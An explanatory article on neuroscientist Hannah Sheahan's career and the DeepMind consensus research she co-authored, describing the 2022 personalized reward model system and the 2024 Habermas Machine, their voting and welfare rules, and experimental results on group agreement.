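# Hannah Sheahan and DeepMind's research on AI-mediated consensus

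## Who Hannah Sheahan is and what the consensus research set out to do

Hannah Sheahan is a neuroscientist who moved into artificial intelligence research at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London. Sheahan co-wrote two papers there on using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help people who disagree find a statement they can all endorse. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict how much each member of a small group would agree with a draft statement, and to choose the draft that suited the group best. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the "Habermas Machine", which also revises its statement after the group criticizes it. The papers have eleven and twelve authors, and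 Sheahan's views on AI and consensus are on record only in them.

### Career

According to Neurotree, an online family tree of researchers, Hannah Sheahan did doctoral work at the University of Cambridge with the neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert from 2014 to 2018, then held a postdoctoral post in experimental psychology at Oxford with Christopher Summerfield until 2020. By November 2022 Sheahan was publishing from DeepMind.

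Besides the consensus paper, Sheahan's page on dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists three others from 2022: one on how people and AI systems interact when the AI may decline to make a prediction, one on Perceiver AR (a model for generating very long sequences), and one, with Summerfield, on how a neural network can learn to count objects in a scene. Sheahan also kept publishing in neuroscience, as second author of a 2023 paper in *Neuron* on how the human brain encodes space during goal-seeking.

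Sheahan's present employer is unclear. The 2024 article by Tessler and colleagues gives Sheahan's affiliation as Google DeepMind, but DeepMind's web page for the article lists Sheahan as an "external author". The page gives the same label to Summerfield and David Parkes, who also hold university posts, so it suggests but doesn't prove that Sheahan has left. As of June 2025, dblp still listed Sheahan's affiliation as Google DeepMind. The October 2024 article is the latest publication on record, though neither dblp nor the *Sheahan, Hannah* page on ML Anthology, a similar index for machine learning, lists any paper later than 2022.

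### Motor planning

Sheahan's Cambridge thesis, *The role of planning in motor learning*, addresses a known difficulty in learning physical skills. A person who reaches for a target while a robot pushes the hand sideways soon learns to push back. If the robot alternates between two opposite pushes, the person normally learns to counter neither, because the correction after one trial undoes the correction after another. Sheahan argues that people can learn both if they have a different plan for each, whereas the predominant view was that the body had to be in a different physical (or perceived) state for each.

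The main evidence comes from *Motor Planning, Not Execution, Separates Motor Memories* (Sheahan, Franklin and Wolpert, 2016), which reports an experiment with 24 people in four groups of six. Participants held the handle of a robot and reached 12 cm to a central target. On most trials the robot pushed at right angles to the hand's motion, with a force proportional to the hand's speed. The direction of the push varied at random between clockwise and counter-clockwise, but a second target beyond the first indicated it by appearing on one side for clockwise pushes and on the other for counter-clockwise ones. The groups differed in when they saw this second target and whether they went on to it.

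| Group | Second target before the reach | Movement on to it, in force-field trials | Learned compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full follow-through | Visible | Yes | About 40% of the push |
| Planning only | Visible, then vanished mid-reach | No | About 40% of the push |
| Execution only | Hidden, then appeared mid-reach | Yes | No significant gain |
| No follow-through | Visible | No | No significant gain |

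The planning-only and no-follow-through groups both saw the second target, and neither moved to it while the robot was pushing. But the planning-only group had to complete the second movement on one trial in three, when there was no sideways push. They could not know in advance which trials these would be, so they had to prepare the movement every time.

The researchers also used those interspersed trials to measure what push the person expected. The robot held the hand to a straight path and recorded how hard the person pressed sideways against it. Without this measure, the execution-only group would have appeared to learn, because their paths became straighter. But they had only stiffened their arms. When the robot stopped pushing, their hands did not veer off in the opposite direction, as they would have after real learning.

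The authors found no significant difference between the two groups that learned (p = 0.90), but with six people in each, the study could have missed a modest one. The contrast between about 40% and no significant learning is the firmer result. They concluded that the brain ties a motor memory to its own internal state during the movement, which the plan sets up beforehand, rather than to the limb's position.

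In *The Importance of Planning in Motor Learning*, a commentary in the same issue of *Neuron*, O’Shea and Shenoy (2016) compare this to a mountain biker who wants to add a backflip to a basic jump. Rebuilding the existing ramp would spoil the basic jump, but a second ramp with its own approach path lets the rider adjust each ramp separately. In later experiments for the thesis, imagining different future movements worked much like planning them, though the principle did not seem to explain how motor memories fade.

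### Number lines in brains and networks

At Oxford, Sheahan moved from studying movement to studying abstract knowledge, and began working with artificial neural networks as well as human participants. She and Fabrice Luyckx, a doctoral student of Summerfield's, shared first authorship of a 2021 *Neuron* paper on how people transfer the ideas of "more" and "less" from one situation to another. For example, a marathon champion and a sprinter run at different speeds, so to call both "fast", a person has to judge each against the usual speeds for their event.

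*Seeing the forest through the trees*, a doctoral thesis (Luyckx, 2020), reports preliminary results from the human half of the work. The analysis included 38 of the 39 people recruited. They watched streams of two-digit numbers while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Whenever a coloured number appeared, they judged whether it was larger or smaller than the last coloured number. Depending on the block, the coloured numbers ranged from 25 to 35, 30 to 40, or 25 to 40. White numbers from the whole range appeared in between, and participants pressed a key if one matched the last coloured number.

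They answered the main task with 94% accuracy, and the range influenced their choices. Using the range is sensible because someone who has forgotten the previous number can still beat chance by answering "larger" whenever the current one is high for its block.

Luyckx then compared the pattern of brain activity for every number in every range. The patterns fell on three parallel lines, one per range, each ordered from low to high. The line for the wide range was compressed to match the other two, so that position along a line reflected relative size within the block. In simplified form, a number x from a range with mean m and width w sits at

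position = (x − m) / w

On this scale, the number 35 is at 0.5 in the 25–35 range (the top), 0 in the 30–40 range (the middle), and about 0.17 in the 25–40 range. A brain area reading such a code could distinguish numbers that are high for their block from those that are low in the same way each time.

The gap between the lines is harder to interpret than their alignment, because each range had its own colour and its own blocks of time. Luyckx tested for this by using brain responses to the white numbers to identify the current range, but wrote that the analysis still needed work to rule out similarity in time as the explanation.

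The other half of the study used recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one input to the next. According to Summerfield Lab's *contextMagnitude*, the published code for the simulations, the team trained a simple network on a version of the same task. Each number reached the network as a separate on/off signal, so nothing indicated that 31 is closer to 32 than to 40. After training, the network's internal activity also formed parallel number lines of equal length, centred on the mean of each range. The team varied whether the ranges came in blocks, whether a cue announced the range, and how good the network's short-term memory was, to find out what made it rely on context. The code's description credits the human experiments to Luyckx. Sheahan's profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, features the network simulations and software for running psychology experiments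 online.

### Sheahan's part in the consensus papers

The documented link between this neuroscience and the consensus research is Summerfield, who supervised Sheahan at Oxford and co-authored both consensus papers. This link is not evidence that the two lines of work share a method.

The 2022 paper is unusually clear about who did what. It marks Michiel Bakker, Martin Chadwick and Sheahan as equal contributors and lists contributions under eleven headings. Sheahan is named under nine of them, including the original conception, the design of the experiments, the training of the models, the scheme for choosing among drafts, the software participants used, data collection and analysis, and the writing. She is not named under operations or the creation of the debate questions.

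Sheahan is listed fourth on the 2024 paper, which names Michael Henry Tessler and Bakker as equal contributors. Its findings are just as much the work of the whole team.

### Language models and the single typical user

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it produces text that resembles an answer. Both consensus systems were developed from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Its largest version, used in 2022, has 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

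Learning to predict text is not enough to make a model useful, so developers usually train it further. One way is supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on selected examples of the output they want, such as good summaries for a summarizing tool.

Another stage uses human ratings. Developers show people two possible outputs, A and B, and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each output a score r, and a common version assumes that

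P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A larger gap between the scores means a more certain preference. Once the reward model works, it can stand in for the human raters. Developers can have the language model write many outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, or train it further to write outputs that score highly.

The formula has no term for the person doing the rating. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by about 0.4, and a system that picks the highest-scoring option will return A every time. The reward model treats the 40% as noise around a shared opinion, though they may be people who want something else.

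Bakker and colleagues accept this simplification for a task such as summarizing an article, where the facts determine what a good summary contains. They object to it for questions like "should we raise taxes on the rich?", on which reasonable and well-informed people disagree. Their reward model therefore takes in a person's written opinion along with the question and a statement, and predicts how that person would respond to the statement. The same statement can score high for one member of a group and low for another, and the system has to find wording that scores well across the whole group.

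This also sets the project apart from automatic summaries of opinions, such as digests of product reviews. Researchers in that field had generally asked outsiders whether a summary matched the reviews. The DeepMind team showed its statements to the people whose opinions had gone into them and asked whether they agreed. The team did not train the model to hold a view of its own or to persuade anyone to adopt one. The authors acknowledge, though, that language models could be used to persuade people, and that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous when it was not.

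### Citizens' assemblies and their limits

The 2024 paper places the same technical problem in a political setting. A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen, representative group of residents who meet to discuss a public question. Countries including France, Canada and Iceland have used large assemblies to help make national policy decisions.

Assemblies are expensive and time-consuming for organizers and participants. They also have to stay small enough for members to hear and answer one another. Tessler and colleagues list other problems: some people are heard more than others, some may take extreme positions to gain influence, and the wish to please others or stay loyal to a group can harden opinions. Studies have found that assemblies can bring opinions together or drive them apart, and can lead to better or worse decisions.

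The authors looked to caucus mediation for a remedy. The mediator talks to each party in private, so nobody has to speak up in front of the others, and then proposes a text that all of them might accept. A human mediator can hold only a limited number of private conversations, but a language model can read written opinions quickly. The system is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge in the public sphere when rational people deliberate under idealized conditions.

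Others had already built software to assist deliberation, but according to Tessler and colleagues, they had not systematically tested how well it worked or measured its effect on people's beliefs. The 2024 study was designed to do both. The researchers asked whether AI mediation helps people find common ground, leaves groups less divided, represents all viewpoints equally, and can support an actual citizens' assembly. The 2022 study had the narrower aim of finding out whether a language model could write a statement that a handful of people with different opinions would agree with.

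## The 2022 system: predicting each person's agreement and choosing a statement

### Questions and opinions

Bakker and colleagues needed thousands of questions on which reasonable people disagree, but wrote only 152 themselves. They showed Chinchilla ten of these at a time and had it produce another in the same style, until they had 3,500 new ones. They then checked every question and removed any that were nonsensical, too technical, about other countries' decisions, or likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views. This left 2,922, mostly on British policy, such as whether to tax sugary drinks or renationalise the railways. They kept 302 of these, covering 14 topics, out of training to test the system later on unfamiliar subjects.

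The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK through a crowdsourcing site and sorted them into 746 groups of four or five. A session covered four questions and took up to an hour. On each question, participants had five minutes to write their opinion in 10 to 200 words, in a text box that blocked pasting. Before seeing any drafts, they also rated their agreement with a position statement, which is the question turned into a claim ("We should lower the speed limit on roads"), from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

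### Drafting, scoring and choosing

The team then gave the opinions to a version of Chinchilla it had fine-tuned for the task. The prompt described a citizens' jury, listed the question and the opinions, and ended just before the jury's conclusion, which the model wrote. The model produced 16 drafts this way, with the opinions in a new random order each time, to vary the drafts and keep the order from mattering.

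A second Chinchilla model, the personalized reward model, then scored every draft for every participant, giving 80 scores for a group of five. The team trained it with the same formula as an ordinary reward model, which depends only on the difference between two scores. Unlike in an ordinary reward model, each score also depended on the participant's written opinion.

The system still had to turn five scores per draft into one. For this the team used a social welfare function, a formula from economics that combines the well-being of individuals into a single figure for the group. They took a whole family of such functions:

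W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of people, uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, and α sets how heavily inequality counts against a draft. At α = 0, W is the ordinary mean, which the authors label "Utilitarian". The formula is undefined at α = 1, where W is instead the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores). As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group. The authors call this limit "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the position of the worst-off person as good as possible.

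The choice of statement can depend on α. Suppose a group of three has two drafts to choose from. Draft A has predicted agreement of 6, 6 and 1, and draft B has 4, 4 and 4.

| Rule | Draft A (6, 6, 1) | Draft B (4, 4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0) | 4.33 | 4 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 3.30 | 4 | B |
| Minimum (α → ∞) | 1 | 4 | B |

The choice switches from A to B when α is about 0.37, so a mild aversion to inequality is enough to reject the draft that one person dislikes. The main experiments used the mean.

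### How the ratings trained both models

Participants rated each statement twice for agreement and quality, using a 7-point scale for each. The researchers dropped anyone whose two sets of ratings matched poorly, which removed about a third of the people in the training data.

The team used the quality ratings to train the model that wrote the drafts. At first, this model was Chinchilla with a prompt and no fine-tuning. The team then did supervised fine-tuning on the statements with an average quality rating above 5, and repeated the process with the improved model. The two rounds produced 3,880 examples.

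The team trained the reward model on the agreement ratings. Each participant rated six statements per question, which makes up to 15 pairs, and the model learned to predict which statement in a pair that person had rated higher. The team discarded pairs whose ratings were no more than one point apart, which left 10,434 pairs.

The team used predicted agreement to choose among drafts, but filtered the drafting model's training statements by quality. If they had kept only the statements that people agreed with, the model would have learned to write a narrow range of popular positions. Filtering by quality kept well-written statements that took different sides, so the 16 drafts could differ in substance and the reward model could choose between different positions.

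### What the statements looked like

The paper illustrates the system with a randomly chosen case about whether to lower speed limits. One participant was happy with the higher limits but wanted lower ones in built-up areas, with better enforcement. Another wanted lower limits generally, to cut pollution, fuel use and deaths. A third thought the limits were mostly fine and liked the reductions around schools and parks. The group statement endorsed the current limits, not the general reduction the second participant wanted, but it addressed that participant's concerns about pollution and fuel use by proposing to teach drivers how speed affects both. It also asked for stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools.

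Other statements combined views less. In an example from the appendix, on whether the government should subsidize house prices, the chosen statement repeats one participant's opinion almost word for word, including a remark about not wanting to give handouts to the idle. It includes nothing from the one participant who opposed subsidies outright.

### Results

In the main evaluation, 530 people in groups of five answered new questions about topics included in training. Another 267 people, in groups of four, answered questions on the topics left out of training. Bakker and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler ones: the fine-tuned model without the selection step, plain Chinchilla prompted with examples, and plain Chinchilla prompted without them. Each system contributed two statements per question.

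Excluding ties, groups preferred the full system to both prompted models in more than 70% of comparisons. The system also did better when the researchers compared the lowest rating in each group instead of the average, so its advantage did not come from pleasing a majority at the expense of the strongest dissenter.

The selection step, the new part of the method, raised agreement less than fine-tuning did. Adding it to the fine-tuned model produced a small but statistically significant gain (β = 0.12, p = 0.011), or about 13% higher odds of a higher rating. Fine-tuning had raised the odds by about 49% over prompting with examples. On the unfamiliar topics, the two gains were closer, at roughly 30% and 42%.

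About half of the rounds in the main evaluation were divisive, meaning that group members took different sides on the position statement. Bakker and colleagues report two further measures for these rounds:

| System | Statements less divisive than the position statement | Rounds with unanimous support |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned, no selection | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Prompted with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
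| Prompted without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

"Unanimous" here means that everyone at least somewhat agreed with one of the system's two statements. The 40.8% unanimity rate is impressive for groups that started out divided, but a prompted model with no special training reached a third. Position statements are also blunt, so almost any text with qualifications will be easier to accept.

A separate experiment compared the system with people. In groups of four, each participant rated three model statements and the opinions of the other three members, without knowing who had written them. Participants' favourite model statement beat their favourite human opinion 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on unfamiliar topics. This doesn't show that the model is better than a person at finding agreement, because the other participants were only giving their own views and, unlike the model, hadn't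 read the rater's opinion.

To test whether the system was just writing bland statements that anyone would accept, the researchers secretly left one or two opinions out of the drafting and compared the ratings. People whose opinions were left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the 7-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings differed by only 0.10 points, with an interval that includes zero. The statements therefore depended on the particular opinions that went into them, though a drop of about half a point also means that much of their appeal was general.

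The authors don't know exactly why people preferred the full system's statements. Those statements also received more "excellent" ratings for quality, so better writing may be part of the reason. The authors also worry that raters may confuse quality with agreement, and that participants who write more confidently could gain more influence over the result.

### The welfare function made no reliable difference

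The team ran another experiment to test whether the choice of α mattered. They had the system select statements using the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum, then scored people's actual ratings by all three rules. None of the rules came out ahead on its own measure, although each should have. In the only comparison that differed reliably from chance, statements chosen by the mean did better for the least satisfied member than statements chosen by the minimum.

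Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the mean already helps dissenters, which leaves the other rules little to improve. Their example on banning smoking in the home fits this. Four participants rated their agreement with the full system's statement 5, 7, 3 and 7, and their agreement with the statement from the model without selection 4, 6, 2 and 4. The full system's statement has the higher mean, geometric mean and minimum. If most sets of drafts are like this, trade-offs such as (6, 6, 1) against (4, 4, 4) will be rare.

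Another possible reason, which the authors don't discuss, is that the reward model learned only from pairs of statements rated by the same person. Adding five points to all of one person's scores wouldn't change which statements the model predicts that person prefers, so the training doesn't fix how one person's scores compare with another's. Such a shift doesn't affect which draft has the highest mean, because every draft's mean rises by the same amount. But the minimum depends on whose score is lowest, so choosing by it could protect the wrong person if scores are shifted arbitrarily. The authors do say that they assume scores are comparable between people "for simplicity".

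An organizer who switched this system to the Rawlsian setting would have no grounds to promise dissenters a better outcome. The experiments support choosing statements by predicted agreement, but they don't favour any one theory of how to weigh people against each other.

### One group's statement and a model's values

The 2022 system solves a limited alignment problem. It fits a text to the four or five people whose opinions it has, and a different group would get a different text. It doesn't determine what values a model should have in general, or what a chatbot should tell a stranger who asks about speed limits.

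Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems answer to people with different values, addresses this wider question. A survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separates three goals. "Overton" pluralism means presenting the range of views people hold, "steerable" pluralism means faithfully adopting a specified perspective, and "distributional" pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in some population would. On speed limits, an Overton answer would present the cases for lowering them and for keeping them. A distributional model trained on the three participants above would mostly defend the current limits and sometimes argue for lower ones.

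The 2022 system returns a single text, so it does none of these things. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish finding one broadly acceptable response from representing the range and prevalence of people's preferences. They add that accurate predictions about individuals, which the personalized reward model aims for, do not show that a system represents a population.

Standard training also combines preferences, but implicitly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary reward model, given unlimited data and flexibility, ranks responses as a Borda count would. In this voting rule, a response scores well if a randomly chosen person is likely to prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The rule favours compromises over answers that divide people, and critics usually complain that it rewards blandness.

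It also can't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the product of the scores is higher for the first. Halpern and colleagues explain that a single comparison from each person can't reveal which response a rule based on that product should pick, because an indifferent population and a bitterly split one produce the same totals. Two comparisons per person can be enough under mild conditions. The 2022 study collected six ratings from each participant on every training question.

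### Later methods

Several newer methods change the rule or when it applies. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far a model trained on comparisons can fall short of the best possible average satisfaction. Nash learning has the best guarantee, ahead of standard reward-model training. It skips the scores and trains a model to do at least as well as any rival in head-to-head comparisons. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a welfare function earlier, to decide whose feedback to collect on a limited budget.

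*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2022 paper and proposes giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A bloc of 30% can reject a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the possible alternatives to it. In tests with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements per topic, the researchers measured what share of voters would have to be ignored before no bloc could reject the winner. On abortion, this share was 0.08% for a veto-based rule, 0.75% for the Borda count, 1.1% for the ranked voting method that the 2024 Habermas Machine uses, and 8.7% for counting only first choices.

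Statements written by a language model also did well with a mixed population, at 0.3% to 1.0%. With only conservative voters, they scored between 11% and 28%, while the veto rule stayed near 0.1%. The voters were language models playing characters, so the figures may not apply to people. But the result points to a weakness in the 2022 design, where one model writes all 16 drafts and no welfare function can help if none of them suits the group.

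Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, deal with this by applying the welfare rule during the writing. Their method builds a statement a word or part of a word at a time and keeps the versions that best suit the least satisfied person. It scores how well a version suits each person by how likely a language model prompted with that person's opinion would be to write the same text. On their measure of the worst fit, where lower is better, the method averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four finished drafts, which is close to the 2022 procedure.

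So the welfare rule may have more effect when it shapes the text than when it selects among finished drafts. But this comparison covered only three questions and used the same kind of score that the method optimizes. No participants rated the statements, and in a separate check the scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings.

A DeepMind team that includes Bakker, Tessler and Summerfield has built on the consensus work more directly in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). The team fine-tuned language models to stand in for individual participants. They count a stand-in as good if the group process leads to results as satisfying as those with the real person, even if the stand-in's wording differs. Researchers could use such stand-ins to test mediation methods before running them with people.

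### Averaging or bargaining

The best-known argument for averaging comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person, and the AI system, chooses consistently under uncertainty, and that the system prefers x to y whenever everyone does. If people also share the same beliefs about the facts, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

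Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should consider themselves equally likely to be any of them. Anyone who accepts all this should choose by the mean rather than the minimum.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that the answers people give in training are often not the preferences the theorem is about. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should reproduce them. Averaging can also let a majority's wishes harm a minority, and AI developers with competing interests have little reason to adopt the result. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) notes that people may also misreport their preferences to influence a model in their favor. In the 2022 system, a participant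 could try this by writing a more extreme opinion than they hold.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align AI systems with norms that people could agree on despite their differences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) makes the related argument that aiming for terms all parties would accept prevents any one of them from imposing its view. Since real negotiations among everyone affected would take far too many resources, the paper proposes that AI systems use approximations that require fewer.

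Requiring everyone's acceptance gives power to whoever is hardest to satisfy. If one statement has predicted agreement scores of (6, 6, 1) and another has (2, 2, 2), the minimum rule selects the second, which lowers two people's scores by four points each to raise the third person's by one. In real bargaining, the party that would lose least if talks failed can hold out for more. An approximated agreement is also only a prediction of what people would accept. Bakker and colleagues could check their predictions by asking the participants, but this is much harder when the parties are everyone who uses a model.

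## The Habermas Machine: mediation in rounds and what the experiments found

Participants in the 2022 study could rate a group statement but couldn't ask for changes. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, lets participants ask for changes. Their article credits Sheahan with contributing to the concept and methodology, but not with running the experiments or writing the text.

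Habermas thought an ideal discussion would exclude nobody who had something relevant to contribute. The software uses caucus mediation to pursue this aim, so participants never address one another. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue that this privacy can make people more candid. However, it also gives participants little chance to build trust or empathy.

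### One round of mediation

Small groups, usually of five, discussed three questions in about an hour. Each question went through the same steps:

1. Participants had five minutes to write their opinions, which averaged 65 words.
2. The machine produced several group statements. Participants rated how strongly they endorsed each one and how well it was argued, then ranked them.
3. A voting rule combined the rankings and picked a winner.
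4. Participants each wrote a critique of the winning statement.
5. The machine wrote revised statements based on the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Participants rated and ranked these too.
6. Participants chose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

For each statement it showed participants, the machine wrote 16 drafts, predicted how each participant would rank them, and applied the same voting rule to the predicted rankings to pick the winner. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

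*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, describes one group's discussion of compulsory voting. The first winning statement mostly opposed compulsory voting but acknowledged that it might have benefits. It also proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, an idea none of the participants had suggested. The revised statement changed only minor details. By the end, four of the five participants agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and one still dissented.

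### What changed from 2022

| | 2022 system | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting model | 70 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Personalized reward model | 70 billion parameters, trained on agreement ratings | 1.4 billion parameters, trained mainly on rankings |
| Choice among 16 drafts | Highest welfare score, normally the mean | Schulze method, applied to predicted rankings |
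| Participants' critiques | None | One round, followed by a revision |

The team had some reason to expect that a smaller reward model would be good enough. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues tested a version of their system in which both models had 1.4 billion parameters. The full-size system beat it in 59% of comparisons, but the small version beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter models about 75% of the time. The small version was trained on data that the large model helped generate, so this result doesn't show that a small model could have done the whole job alone.

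The researchers collected training data for the new system from 2,473 people in 578 groups. The reward model still learned from pairs of statements, but the pairs now came from participants' rankings. It also learned to predict whether people would consider a statement well written.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* reports that tests of the Habermas Machine with parts removed showed that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. In 2022, fine-tuning the drafting model had raised agreement more than the selection step did, so predicting individual preferences seems to have mattered more in the Habermas Machine.

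### Why the voting rule matters

When one model writes 16 drafts from the same five opinions, some of them are likely to be nearly identical. This can distort an election. In an invented example, five people rank three near-copies, A1, A2 and A3, and one different statement, B:

| Participant | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | A2 | A3 | B |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | A3 | B |
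| 3 | A3 | A1 | A2 | B |
| 4 | B | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| 5 | B | A1 | A2 | A3 |

If only first choices count, B wins with two votes, though three of the five people put it last. If the statements are compared in pairs, A1 wins, because it beats B by 3 to 2 and its near-copies, A2 and A3, by 4 to 1 each. Without A2 and A3 on the ballot, A1 would have won under both rules.

Voting theorists call such near-copies clones. As Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022) explain in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one neither helps nor harms the options that aren't its clones. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, fails this test because clones can help an option win, whereas they can hurt it when only first choices count. Suppose three people prefer B to A and two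 prefer A to B. If two clones of A join the ballot and everyone ranks A above its clones, A gets 12 points and B gets 9.

The Schulze method is independent of clones. It compares every pair of options, and any option that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no option does. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method then also counts indirect victories, which are only as strong as their weakest step. A beats C through B with a strength of 6, which exceeds C's direct victory of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct victory of 7 exceeds the strength of B's route to A through C, which is 5. A therefore wins. The Debian software project adopted the method in 2003 (Schulze, *The Schulze Method of Voting*, 2018), and many other organizations have followed.

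Clones alone don't explain the change from 2022, because under the mean used then, adding a near-copy of one draft didn't alter any other draft's score. But the mean requires one person's scores to be comparable with another's, which *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* calls a questionable assumption. If the reward model spreads one person's scores more widely, that person has more influence on the mean. A ranking uses only the order of the scores, so people also gain less by exaggerating how much they like or dislike something.

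The drawback is that rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one draft to another. In the earlier choice between a draft with predicted agreement of (6, 6, 1) and one with (4, 4, 4), two of the three people prefer the first. The Schulze method gives everyone an equal vote, so it selects that draft however much the third person dislikes it.

### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements that the group preferred. They were not professionals, but the LessWrong explainer overstates this by calling them untrained.

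The other participants compared one statement from the mediator with one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality.

The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and longer statements tended to get better ratings, so length may have helped the machine. It kept its advantage in endorsement when the researchers controlled for length. Neither side had a critique phase, so the experiment compared only first attempts. A skilled mediator who could ask questions and revise a draft might do considerably better than these volunteers.

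The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. The outsiders rated the machine's as clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to represent the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's abstract calls the machine's statements more "unbiased", which fits the finding about the writer's opinion better than the one about fair summaries.

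The researchers see more promise in the machine's speed and scale than in its ability to outperform people, because it produced statements within seconds while the mediators needed several minutes.

### What the critiques added

The main experiments involved 1,692 people in three cohorts, who completed 1,047 rounds. Participants chose the winning revised statement over the winning initial one 68% of the time in the first cohort, 64% in the second and 66% in the third.

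People may prefer a revision only because they put effort into it. To rule this out, the researchers recruited another 245 people and had all of them write critiques, then showed them statements from two versions of the machine, one that had received the critiques and one that had not. The groups still ranked the statements based on critiques higher, even after a correction for length, so the critiques had improved the text itself.

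### Whether groups became less divided

A group can approve a shared text without anyone changing their mind about the issue. To measure changes of mind, participants rated a position statement for every question before the first round and again after the last. The researchers then calculated group agreement:

group agreement = 100 × |number who agree − number who disagree| / group size

A group of five scores 20 points on the index if it splits 3 to 2, 60 if it splits 4 to 1, and 100 if it is unanimous. The index counts only which side people are on, so a person who moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" doesn't change the score.

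On average, group agreement rose by about eight points (8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 in the three cohorts). In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises agreement by 40 points, so an eight-point rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In surveys after each round, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of cases and had not changed in 60%.

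A control experiment tested whether reading other people's opinions would have the same effect without mediation. The 372 participants, in 75 groups, rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Their group agreement did not change (−0.5 points, p = 0.64), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant. Mediation therefore increased agreement more than silent reading did. Because the control participants wrote no critiques and had no conversation, the experiment doesn't show how mediation compares with an ordinary discussion.

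The effect also does not seem to depend on AI. In an exploratory analysis of the rounds that human mediators won, the researchers found a similar convergence. They suggest that caucus mediation itself may be responsible.

### Minority views in the text and in the outcome

A mediator that wins approval by writing what the majority thinks may ignore the minority. The researchers checked for this using text embeddings. Each embedding here is a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

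For every question, the team embedded a plain "yes" answer and a plain "no" answer, drew a line between them, and placed opinions and group statements along it. The opinions' scores on this line correlated with participants' own ratings of the position statement (r = 0.64), but explained only about 41% of the variation in those ratings. Of the group statements, 96% fell between the most extreme opinions in their group.

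The next step was to treat each group statement as a weighted average of the opinions. In simplified form:

statement = w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position

Here w is the minority's weight. In an invented example, "no" is at 0 and "yes" at 1, the majority's opinions average 0.8, and the minority's average 0.3. A statement at 0.655 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. If a revision moves the statement to 0.62, the weight rises to 0.36.

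Tessler and colleagues found that minorities, who made up 29% of their groups on average, had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36, more than their share. The researchers' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and the revision takes those objections into account.

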